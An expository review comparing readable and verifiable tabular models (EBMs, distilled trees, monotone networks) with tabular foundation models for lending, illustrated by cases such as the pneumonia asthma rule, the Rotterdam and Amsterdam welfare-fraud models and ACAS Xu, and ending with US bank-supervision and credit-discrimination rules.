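Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of model on small regression tables, with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features, in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. Ranked by average error, TabPFN came first (average rank 1.63), followed by an EBM (2.26) and XGBoost (3.30). A single decision tree came last (4.78). Ranks do not show how much accuracy is lost, and tables with so few features leave little room for complicated interactions. Standard tree programs choose one split at a time, and Rudin notes that they can use 200 conditions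 where 5 would be as accurate, so a program that searches for the best small tree might do better.

TabPFN also helped to build the EBM in this experiment. The researchers hid different combinations of columns from TabPFN and recorded how its predictions changed. This identified groups of features whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. They gave the EBM the groups that turned up most often. EBMs built this way ranked better on average than those that used the standard method of choosing pairs. The finished EBM runs without TabPFN, so any proof about it is complete. However, the method can pick groups of three features, which are harder to plot. If two such groups have two features in common, the quick check for monotonicity can also fail to prove monotonicity that holds.

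None of these experiments compared an EBM with TabPFN-3, but adding two other gaps gives a rough estimate for lending. The EBM trailed CatBoost by 0.004 on average, and CatBoost trailed TabPFN-3 by an average of 0.014 in the lending study by Baesens and colleagues. A lender that chose an EBM over TabPFN-3 would then correctly order about 180 fewer pairs of borrowers per 10,000. The two gaps come from different datasets, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. Readable models probably lose some accuracy to the best foundation models, but the loss on ordinary consumer credit is small.

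### A new linear rule for each applicant

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) get closer to a foundation model's accuracy by tailoring the formula to each applicant. Their method, TICL³, first fits a linear formula to the predictions that the foundation model TabICLv2 makes for the whole table. For each new applicant, it finds the past cases that the network represents as most similar and fits a second linear formula to the first one's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two formulas, and the network supplies only the targets and the similar cases.

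Suppose the combined formula starts from 0.70 and adds 0.01 for each thousand of income above the average of 45, and 0.02 for each unit of contract length above the average of 8. An applicant with an income of 30 and a contract length of 9 gets 0.70 − 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.57, and this sum is the actual calculation rather than a post-hoc explanation of it.

Across 386 evaluations on classification tables, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost 266 times. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not show why the network picked particular neighbours or targets.

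An exact calculation for one applicant also proves very little about other applicants. Someone with an income of 31 may have different neighbours, and the formula for that person might start from 0.60. With the same weights and the same contract, the score is 0.60 − 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.48. A higher income raises the score in both formulas, yet the applicant who earns more gets the lower score. A lender could therefore show each applicant an exact calculation and still have a model that is not monotone in income.

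### Teaching boosted trees to imitate a foundation model

Distillation trains a student model on the predictions of an accurate teacher model. The teacher's probabilities can contain more information than the recorded outcomes. If a borrower repaid but the teacher gives a 55% chance of repayment, training on that probability leads the student to score similar borrowers as close cases.

*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 classification datasets. A foundation model can copy the answer when it scores a labelled case it was given. To prevent this, the researchers divided the training data into five parts and had the teacher score each part using only the other four. They then trained students on a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the true outcomes. Each tree-ensemble student had 300 trees of depth 6.

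The teacher, TabICLv2, had an average AUC of 0.908. XGBoost averaged 0.872 without a teacher and 0.882 as its student, while CatBoost averaged 0.876 without a teacher. Tanna and colleagues report that the student keeps 96.5% of the accuracy of the best teacher on each dataset. This is less impressive than it sounds, because CatBoost reaches about 96% of TabICLv2's average without a teacher. The student closes about a fifth of the gap between CatBoost and TabICLv2 (0.006 of 0.032), and just over a quarter of the gap between XGBoost without a teacher and TabICLv2 (0.010 of 0.036).

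The student's advantage over CatBoost was larger on datasets with fewer features, averaging 0.011 on those with at most 21 features and 0.001 on those with more. On a dataset of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, the teacher was slightly worse than CatBoost, and the student scored 0.950 against CatBoost's 0.978. All the boosted trees used fixed settings with no tuning for each dataset, although the study's abstract describes the CatBoost baseline as "tuned". Tuning them for each dataset might remove some or all of the student's advantage. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

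Tanna and colleagues did not determine how much the teacher's probabilities contribute to the gain. In a separate test on five small datasets, their neural-network students had a higher AUC when they learned from the true outcomes alone (0.863 against 0.829), but the researchers did not report the same test for tree students.

Speed may be the better reason to distil. The student takes about 2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 151 for the teacher on a graphics processor. The student is also a fixed function that doesn't need the table of past loans, so a proof about it stays valid until the lender retrains it.

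A proof about the student does not apply to the teacher. If a verifier proves that the student never lowers an applicant's score for a higher income, the teacher may still do so. This matters only if the teacher still makes some decisions, for example when the lender sends difficult cases back to it. The student can also learn a fault from the teacher, so the lender has to verify the student like any other ensemble. The student has 300 trees, fewer than the largest ensembles SViM has verified, though those had shallower trees.

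### Networks with built-in guarantees

A designer can sometimes build a network whose structure guarantees a property, so nobody has to search for counterexamples. Monotonicity is the simplest case. The sample unit in the loan example's network has a positive weight on income, so a higher income can never lower its output. The same holds for the final score if every first-layer weight on income and every weight in the later layers is zero or positive. Training can enforce this by representing each of these weights as a square, which is never negative. The proof takes a few lines and works for a network of any size.

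Under this restriction, a network whose units all have the form max(0, z) can only produce scores that rise at a constant or increasing rate as income grows. It cannot learn that an extra thousand matters a lot at an income of 20,000 and hardly at all at 200,000. Adding units of the form min(0, z), which rise and then level off, removes this limit and keeps the guarantee.

Designers can limit the effect of small errors in a similar way. If the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most 1, an error of ε in every input can move the final score by at most ε. With all inputs on the same scale, an applicant who is 3 points above the cutoff then stays above it as long as every error is smaller than 3. A boosted ensemble can't be guaranteed to behave this way because its score jumps at thresholds. However, the limit on weights also makes the network respond slowly to every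 feature, including those where a small change should matter.

Neural additive models are designed to be readable. According to Jia and colleagues, they replace the trees of an EBM with small neural networks, each of which learns the curve for one feature, and the model adds up the results. A lender can plot every curve, and the curves' lowest and highest points give the exact range of possible scores. The curves are not automatically monotone, but a designer can use the non-negative weights described above for any feature that needs them. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a related model, GAMformer, which takes a table of labelled cases and produces all the curves in one pass. Because the curves depend on that table, a proof about them holds only until the lender changes it.

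TabArena included no monotone or additive networks, so its results do not show how much accuracy they lose. An additive network without pairwise terms should perform poorly wherever features interact strongly, as the EBM did on the coupon data. A monotonicity constraint might reduce accuracy very little if risk does fall with income. When there are few past loans, it could even improve accuracy by preventing the model from learning chance reversals of that trend.

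These designs weaken the case for trees, since a network can have the property that a lender wanted to prove. But programs that train trees can also enforce monotonicity, by rejecting any split that would give a higher income a lower value. The large-spread ensembles described earlier are also restricted during training to make them easier to check.

### Limiting what a network can decide

A lender can leave the network unrestricted and apply a final rule to its recommendations. If the rule refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, no applicant above that limit can get a loan, whatever the network recommends. The lender has to check only the rule and make sure that no decision bypasses it.

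Monotonicity is also possible this way. To score an applicant, the lender runs the network on each income in a fixed list, up to the applicant's own, and uses the highest result. A higher income can only add results to compare, so the final score never falls as income rises. This works even for a tabular foundation model, as long as the table of past loans stays the same. However, it can make the probabilities worse. In the earlier invented example with three past loans, the prediction fell from 79% at an income of 40 to 12% at 60. The corrected model gives both applicants 79%, which is monotonic but ignores the default of the only past borrower with an income of 60.

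As a softer limit, the lender could combine a network with a verified model by letting the network move the probability at most 5 percentage points up or down from that of a monotone EBM. If the EBM gives 57% and the network 70%, the final figure is 62%. When two applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more can end up at most 10 points lower, because each final figure is within 5 points of an EBM prediction that never falls as income rises. Likewise, if the EBM does not use a protected feature, changing only that feature can move the final figure by at most 10 points. The guarantee is weaker than full monotonicity, but it needs no proof about the network.

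The loss of accuracy depends on how often the limit changes the network's output and whether those changes improve it. A lender can measure both on past loans before using the system. A very wide limit rarely changes anything and guarantees little, while a very narrow one turns the system into the EBM. In either case, an applicant may still be refused because of something inside the network that nobody can read.

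| Route | Accuracy | What people can read | What can be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.004 AUC below CatBoost on average on four lending datasets; much worse on some other tables | The whole model, if it has few pairs | Monotonicity directly from the curves; other properties with more work |
| Linear rule for each applicant (TICL³) | 1.1 points below TabICLv2 | The calculation for one applicant, but not how the network shaped it | Little about other applicants |
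| Boosted trees taught by a foundation model | 0.006 AUC above untuned CatBoost; 0.026 below the teacher | Little | The same properties as for other ensembles of that size, using a verifier |
| Monotone network | Not measured in TabArena | The direction in which chosen features act | Monotonicity, by design |
| Neural additive model | Not measured in TabArena; likely to suffer where features interact | All its curves | Exact range of scores; monotonicity if built in |
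| Network with a limited output | Depends on how often the limit applies | The limiting rule | Only what the limit enforces |

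## What happened when such models were used

A model that people can read or verify leads to better decisions only if someone notices a fault and acts on it. Results so far are mixed. In experiments with 3,800 people, seeing how a model worked did not help them decide when to follow it, and sometimes made them worse at catching its mistakes. In a hospital project, a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern before anyone used the model on patients. Two Dutch cities abandoned tree-based models meant to detect welfare fraud, and one of those models was readable. Researchers proved many properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but also found situations in which those networks would let aircraft nearly collide.

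### One bedroom, three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people recruited online to estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Most participants saw a model's prediction for each apartment and could follow it or adjust it. The model was a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also compared a version with two features to one with eight. They chose apartments for which the two versions almost always gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

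People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but on average the model alone was more accurate than people using it.

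The researchers tested whether people catch mistakes by using a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing its weights disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning about the unusual combination. Their estimates improved, and seeing the weights made no significant difference among them. A lender might therefore prevent more errors by warning loan officers about unusual applications than by showing them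 the model's formula.

A defender of Rudin's argument could answer that the participants were laypeople paid a dollar or two to price apartments, and that none of them saw a decision tree or a list of rules. A better answer is that the researchers themselves found apartments the model would misprice by looking at its weights, which showed that it overvalued bathrooms. Readability helped them search for faults in advance, even though it did not help participants working through one case after another.

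Other experiments also found small effects. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports no evidence that the number of features affects how well people recognise the more accurate model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a study of 280 people, found slightly lower error rates with a readable model, but transparency alone did not reliably make people use the model more.

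Some studies measure people's understanding of a model or their trust in it, instead of the decisions they make with it. For *ReShap* (2026), researchers asked 50 people to work out which move a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and to rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. Good scores on either measure would not show that people use the model well. In the apartment experiments, the people who best predicted the model's output were no better than others at judging when to follow it.

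None of these experiments gave people a formal proof, so they do not show how a proof affects decisions. A lender could test this with the staff who approve its models. One group would get accuracy figures, and the other would also get a verifier's report, such as a proof about income and a pair of applicants whom the model treats differently because of a child. The lender would count how often each group rejected or repaired a faulty model. A proof might help more than a formula because nobody has to spot the fault while handling cases. It might also do harm if staff trust a verified model on matters the proof does not cover.

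### The asthma rule

Experiments like these leave out developers and managers, who may have months to inspect a model. The evidence about them comes from individual projects, which can show that a failure is possible or that a method can work, but not how often either happens. The projects that outsiders know about are also unusual. Rotterdam, for instance, was the only one of dozens of cities to give reporters full access to its model. Nobody ran a tree ensemble and a neural network side by side in any of the four projects below, so we can only guess how the other choice would have turned out.

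The oldest of the four cases dates from the 1990s, when researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was more accurate than the readable models. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that a set of rules learned from the same data included the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

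The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, yet they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, explains in *Transparent ML* (2017) that pneumonia patients with asthma tended to seek help sooner, and that doctors treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their risk fell below that of other patients.

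Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of asthma patients would die under ordinary care and 6% under intensive care, while 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. If every asthma patient gets intensive care and the others get ordinary care, the recorded death rates are 6% for asthma patients and 10% for everyone else. A model that learns these rates describes the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would choose the asthma patients first and expose them to the 20% risk.

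Accuracy tests could not have revealed this, because the patients in the test data had received the same treatment. The team also could not collect better data without withholding care from people with asthma. They decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, even though these had a lower AUC. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but an analyst could correct it by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive number. The network had probably learned it too, but Caruana worried more that it might contain other bad patterns that the rules had not revealed.

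This is good but limited evidence for readability. The network was never used on patients, so nobody knows how much harm the decision prevented, or how many patients a less accurate model would have misjudged. The rule also stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, and a fault that agreed with their expectations might have gone unnoticed.

*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes an explainable boosting machine that predicted pneumonia risk. The model associated lower risk with asthma, a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway. Its curve for age went wrong above 100, which Caruana fixed by forcing the curve to be monotone. Caruana considers the unrepaired model right for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, but a hospital has to repair the model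 before using it to choose whom to treat.

### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a gradient-boosted ensemble to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some only had to show documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained and analyzed the model. It had 500 trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city wanted to discover changes in recipients' finances and living situations quickly, and nothing in the account suggests that it chose trees because they can be verified.

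The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better at predicting fraud than picking people at random. Random checks had found irregularities in about 21% of recipients, so the model was probably right about roughly 32% of the people it flagged, and the other 68% were investigated despite having done nothing wrong.

To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the training data, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. This tests whether the scores are insensitive to gender, but only for people in the records. The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. In a similar test, it flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch.

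The same method showed where differences between groups came from. Parents appeared among the highest scores almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data. When the reporters changed only the number of children, giving everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came through other columns associated with parenthood, such as the length of a person's relationships. By contrast, other characteristics partly hid the effect of gender. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, but the difference grew to almost 0.02 when only gender changed.

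The reporters did not have the results of the investigations, so they could show that the model scored some groups higher, but not that it was wrong about them more often. A group's higher scores might reflect more fraud or past investigators scrutinizing that group more closely.

There was good reason to doubt that the training data was representative. About half the people in it had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in the random checks. Some were included because of anonymous tips, and others because of campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was still by far the most influential input, and the model gave younger people higher scores.

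Rotterdam had written a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but its handbook for data scientists didn't mention the script and nobody used it. Other internal tests did find bias. The city changed the model's inputs four times but could not remove the bias. It suspended the model in 2021, two years before the reporters published their findings.

### Amsterdam's readable model

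Amsterdam officials wanted to avoid the scandals that such models had caused elsewhere in the Netherlands. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes their attempt, a model called Smart Check that screened new welfare applications. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which performs almost as well as ordinary boosted trees on many tabular datasets, so that staff and applicants could understand its predictions. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The officials hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of those they investigated.

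They also asked for outside opinions. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but a council of welfare recipients and their advocates did not. The city used fewer inputs and dropped age because of the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on recent applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

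| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the fourth. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally cannot make all four measures equal for both groups. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

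To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to other applicants, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. However, the gap in the fourth measure grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

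In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city ended the project that November. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

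The cutoff was probably one cause of the extra investigations. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, it flags 300 correctly and 125 wrongly. If only 70 do, it flags 42 correctly and about 230 wrongly. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cutoff, but that the new bias was harder to explain.

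Chance may account for part of that bias. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in 13. This is only an illustration, because the true group sizes may differ, but it suggests that the pilot was too small to determine whether the model was biased.

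Since the decision, caseworkers have gone back to screening applications without the model. They, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often when the city tested them.

Openness did help outsiders examine the model. The city gave reporters several versions of it and ran the reporters' tests on data it could not legally share. It also listed Smart Check in a public register, but such information can become outdated. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use" but keeps the city's earlier claims that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

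### Networks for avoiding collisions

In aviation, a neural network was easier to fit on board than a decision tree, and researchers could still verify it. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft to either report no conflict or advise a weak or strong turn left or right. Its developers calculated the best advice for millions of situations in advance and stored the results in a table. Even a reduced version of the table is more than 2 gigabytes, but older certified aircraft computers need something smaller than about 120 megabytes.

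Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, looked for a smaller model that gives the same advice as the table. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes disagreed with the table in more than 6% of situations. A neural network took up 2.4 megabytes and, in simulated encounters, did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. They tested single trees, not ensembles, so the comparison is incomplete, but it shows that trees can have drawbacks other than lower predictive accuracy.

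The developers later split the task among 45 small networks with five inputs each. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on some or all of them. For 42 networks, they proved that the system never reports "no conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property, about distant, slower aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. They also found a counterexample in which one network's output contradicted the table, and planned to correct the network by retraining it.

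A counterexample can mean that the property was badly chosen. Katz and colleagues expected that "no conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and slow. Thirty-five networks violated this property. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn that is already under way.

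These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time, so they don't show that the aircraft stay apart as both keep moving and the system gives new advice every second. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran therefore checked whole encounters. They started from near-collisions, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards second by second to see whether any encounter could end there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. When they found a dangerous encounter, they replayed it without rounding.

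The search usually found near-collisions in less than a minute, even though it assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. In one encounter, the drone had already moved out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. Random testing would have missed many such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when the altitude difference was constant, but only about one near-collision per 14 batches when it was changing.

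They also proved a much narrower claim, that no encounter ends in a near-collision if the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs. The proof took about 32 minutes. It relied only on running the networks many times, so the method would work for a tree ensemble or any other model with few inputs.

The networks remained a proposal. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), certified tables hold the logic used in operation. The paper compares five of the 45 networks with the tables and finds that they agree in 92–99% of the situations that need no turn, but in only 57–70% of those that do. Julian and colleagues had reported 90–94% for turns, but for a single network with seven inputs. In both comparisons, overall accuracy was high but agreement was weaker in the situations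 that matter most, those that need a turn.

Two newer designs keep the table's advice exactly:

- Boniol and colleagues store it as a binary decision diagram, which works like a decision tree whose identical branches have been merged. They can check properties directly on the diagram.
- Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, combine a network with a small table of the inputs it gets wrong. The network handles at least 97% of situations, and the small table corrects the rest. They tested this on simplified versions of the system, and the guarantee covers the points of a grid but not the values between them.

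Both designs depend on the original table, which gives the intended answer for every situation on the grid, so engineers can compare a model with it point by point. Lenders and welfare offices have no table that gives the right decision for every possible applicant.

### Which failures a verifier could have found

The table sorts the main failures by whether a verifier could have found them.

| Project | Failure | Could a verifier have found it? | How people found it |
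|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Asthma lowers predicted risk | Yes, if someone had thought to state the property | They read a simpler model |
| Pneumonia | Records show risk after treatment, and hospitals need risk before it | No | Doctors explained the pattern |
| Rotterdam | Gender changes the score | Yes | Reporters changed one column at a time |
| Rotterdam | Training data misrepresents recipients | No | Reporters compared it with city statistics |
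| Amsterdam | Some groups suffer more wrongful flags | No | Staff checked flagged applications |
| ACAS Xu | A network gives wrong advice | Yes | Verification and simulation |
| ACAS Xu | A series of advice leads to a near-collision | Yes, once the property included the aircraft's motion | Bak and Tran searched whole encounters |

A simpler test was sometimes enough, even where a verifier could have helped. Rotterdam could see from its own list of inputs that the model used gender. It could also have learned how often gender mattered by changing that column for everyone in the data, as the reporters did. The pneumonia team could have tested its network by switching asthma on and off in each patient's record. A proof adds most when such tests find nothing, or when a rare failure could kill someone, as with aircraft.

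Amsterdam's Smart Check failed in a different way. It did not have gender as an input, so it was insensitive to gender throughout the pilot. Women were still wrongly flagged at a higher rate. That rate also depends on who applies, how the other inputs differ between groups, and which applications turn out to be in order, and a verifier is given none of this information.

The prediction target was also a problem because Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some applicants, a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would flag those applicants too often. Proving properties of the model or examining its curves more closely would not correct this.

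Replacing the trees with a neural network would not have solved these problems in either city, but better outcome data might have helped. If a welfare office investigates a small random sample of applications regardless of their scores, it can estimate, for each group, how many contain errors and how many of those the model misses. The drawback is that most of the people in the sample will have done nothing wrong. But without such a sample, the office knows little about applicants whom neither the model nor its caseworkers flagged.

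## What laws and supervisors ask for

The last premise of the case for trees is that the law rewards proof or readability. None of the main legal texts on lending, medicine or aviation favors tree ensembles over neural networks, and none requires formal proof of a learned model's properties. Several require reasons for decisions, and most require or expect testing. A lender therefore gains some legal benefit from a model that people can read, but very little from choosing a large tree ensemble over a network.

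### Bank supervision in the United States

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) is the main federal text on how large banks should manage their models. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011.

The agencies list complexity as a source of inherent risk in a model, along with its assumptions, input quality and data limits. They also consider how much the bank relies on the model, and for what. A readable model that prices every mortgage may therefore need closer oversight than a neural network that sorts marketing letters. But if two models do the same job, the more complex one carries more inherent risk and needs more rigorous testing.

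A bank normally checks that a model's design is sound before using it. The agencies accept that studying the underlying theory may be impractical for some models, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. For example, a bank could score the same applicants with a foundation model and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), then investigate the cases where the two disagree. This comparison would count as evidence that the foundation model is sound, even if nobody at the bank could interpret it. A proof of monotonicity could also help show that a design is sound, but the guidance gives such proofs no special weight.

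The agencies give more attention to testing. They mention tests on data from outside the training sample and from later periods, and describe how banks should keep comparing predictions with outcomes once a model is in use. The random splits in the lending benchmark by Baesens and colleagues would cover only the first of these checks.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. A tabular foundation model has much in common with the networks that generate text, but it outputs a probability of default, so the guidance probably applies to it. A bank that buys such a model should still find out how it works, what data its developer used and how well it performs. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A hand-written rule that refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income would probably fall outside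 it, while a list of rules learned from past loans would not.

The guidance is not enforceable in itself. The agencies state that they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and said that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* points out that such a request would not impose new rules.

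### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. Telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B and an official commentary. According to the commentary's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored and include every principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

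A refused applicant therefore receives much less than a readable model could provide. The lender still has to identify the right factors, which is easier with some models than others. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the stated reasons for refusal. This suits a traditional scorecard, or an EBM without pairwise terms, because each factor has its own points.

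The method does not always identify a single factor behind a refusal, as the three-tree ensemble from the loan example shows. An applicant with an income of 30, one child and a contract of 9 scores +0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.3 and is refused. Suppose that applicants who only just pass average +0.3 on the income tree, −0.1 on the contract tree and 0 on the third tree. The refused applicant's largest shortfall is 0.5, on the third tree, but that tree uses income and children together. With no children, or with an income of 50, the third tree would have given +0.1 and the lender would have approved the loan, so the lender could reasonably name income, children or both as the reason.

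In an ensemble of 500 trees, most features share trees with many others. Lenders can divide up the score with Shapley values, which average how much each feature changes the output as features are added in different orders. Programs can calculate common versions of these values exactly and quickly for tree ensembles, but usually have to approximate them for neural networks. This gives trees a modest legal advantage. Another reasonable rule for dividing up the score can rank the reasons differently, and the commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its own methods, whatever the type of model.

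The commentary also covers lenders that combine a model with other checks. If a lender refuses an applicant under an automatic rule, it must disclose the factor in that rule. If the applicant passes the scoring model but fails a loan officer's review, the reasons must come from the review. A lender that adds a debt limit to a neural network can therefore easily explain refusals based on the limit, but it still needs reliable reasons for those based on the network's score.

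### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once applied these duties explicitly to complex models. Its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. A note added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, from 2023, dealt with the sample forms that many lenders use to give reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender may not tick the closest reason on the form if it is not the actual one.

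In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents, all listed in Forvis Mazars' *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, & Advisory Opinions*. The agency said it would issue guidance only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers, writes in its note *Consumer Financial Protection Act* that the agency did not dispute what the documents said.

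The duty to give accurate reasons survived the withdrawal because it comes from the statute and the regulation. Applicants can still sue a lender that gives inaccurate reasons. But lenders no longer have an official statement that singles out post-hoc explanations as something to check, and they have less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce the duty. The withdrawal therefore reduced the pressure on lenders to use readable models.

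### Discrimination and the value of a fairness proof

US law has recognised two main forms of credit discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means harming a protected group disproportionately through a rule that looks neutral. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that under the old Regulation B, even an unintentional impact could be unlawful unless the rule met a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet.

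The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July, removed this "effects test". The agency argues that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics but does not mention the effects of a lender's actions. The Supreme Court had relied on such wording when it accepted disparate-impact claims under other laws. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that the Court used "on the basis of" in its original disparate-impact decision, and that Congress had that decision in mind when it wrote ECOA. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, and two have assumed without deciding that such claims are possible.

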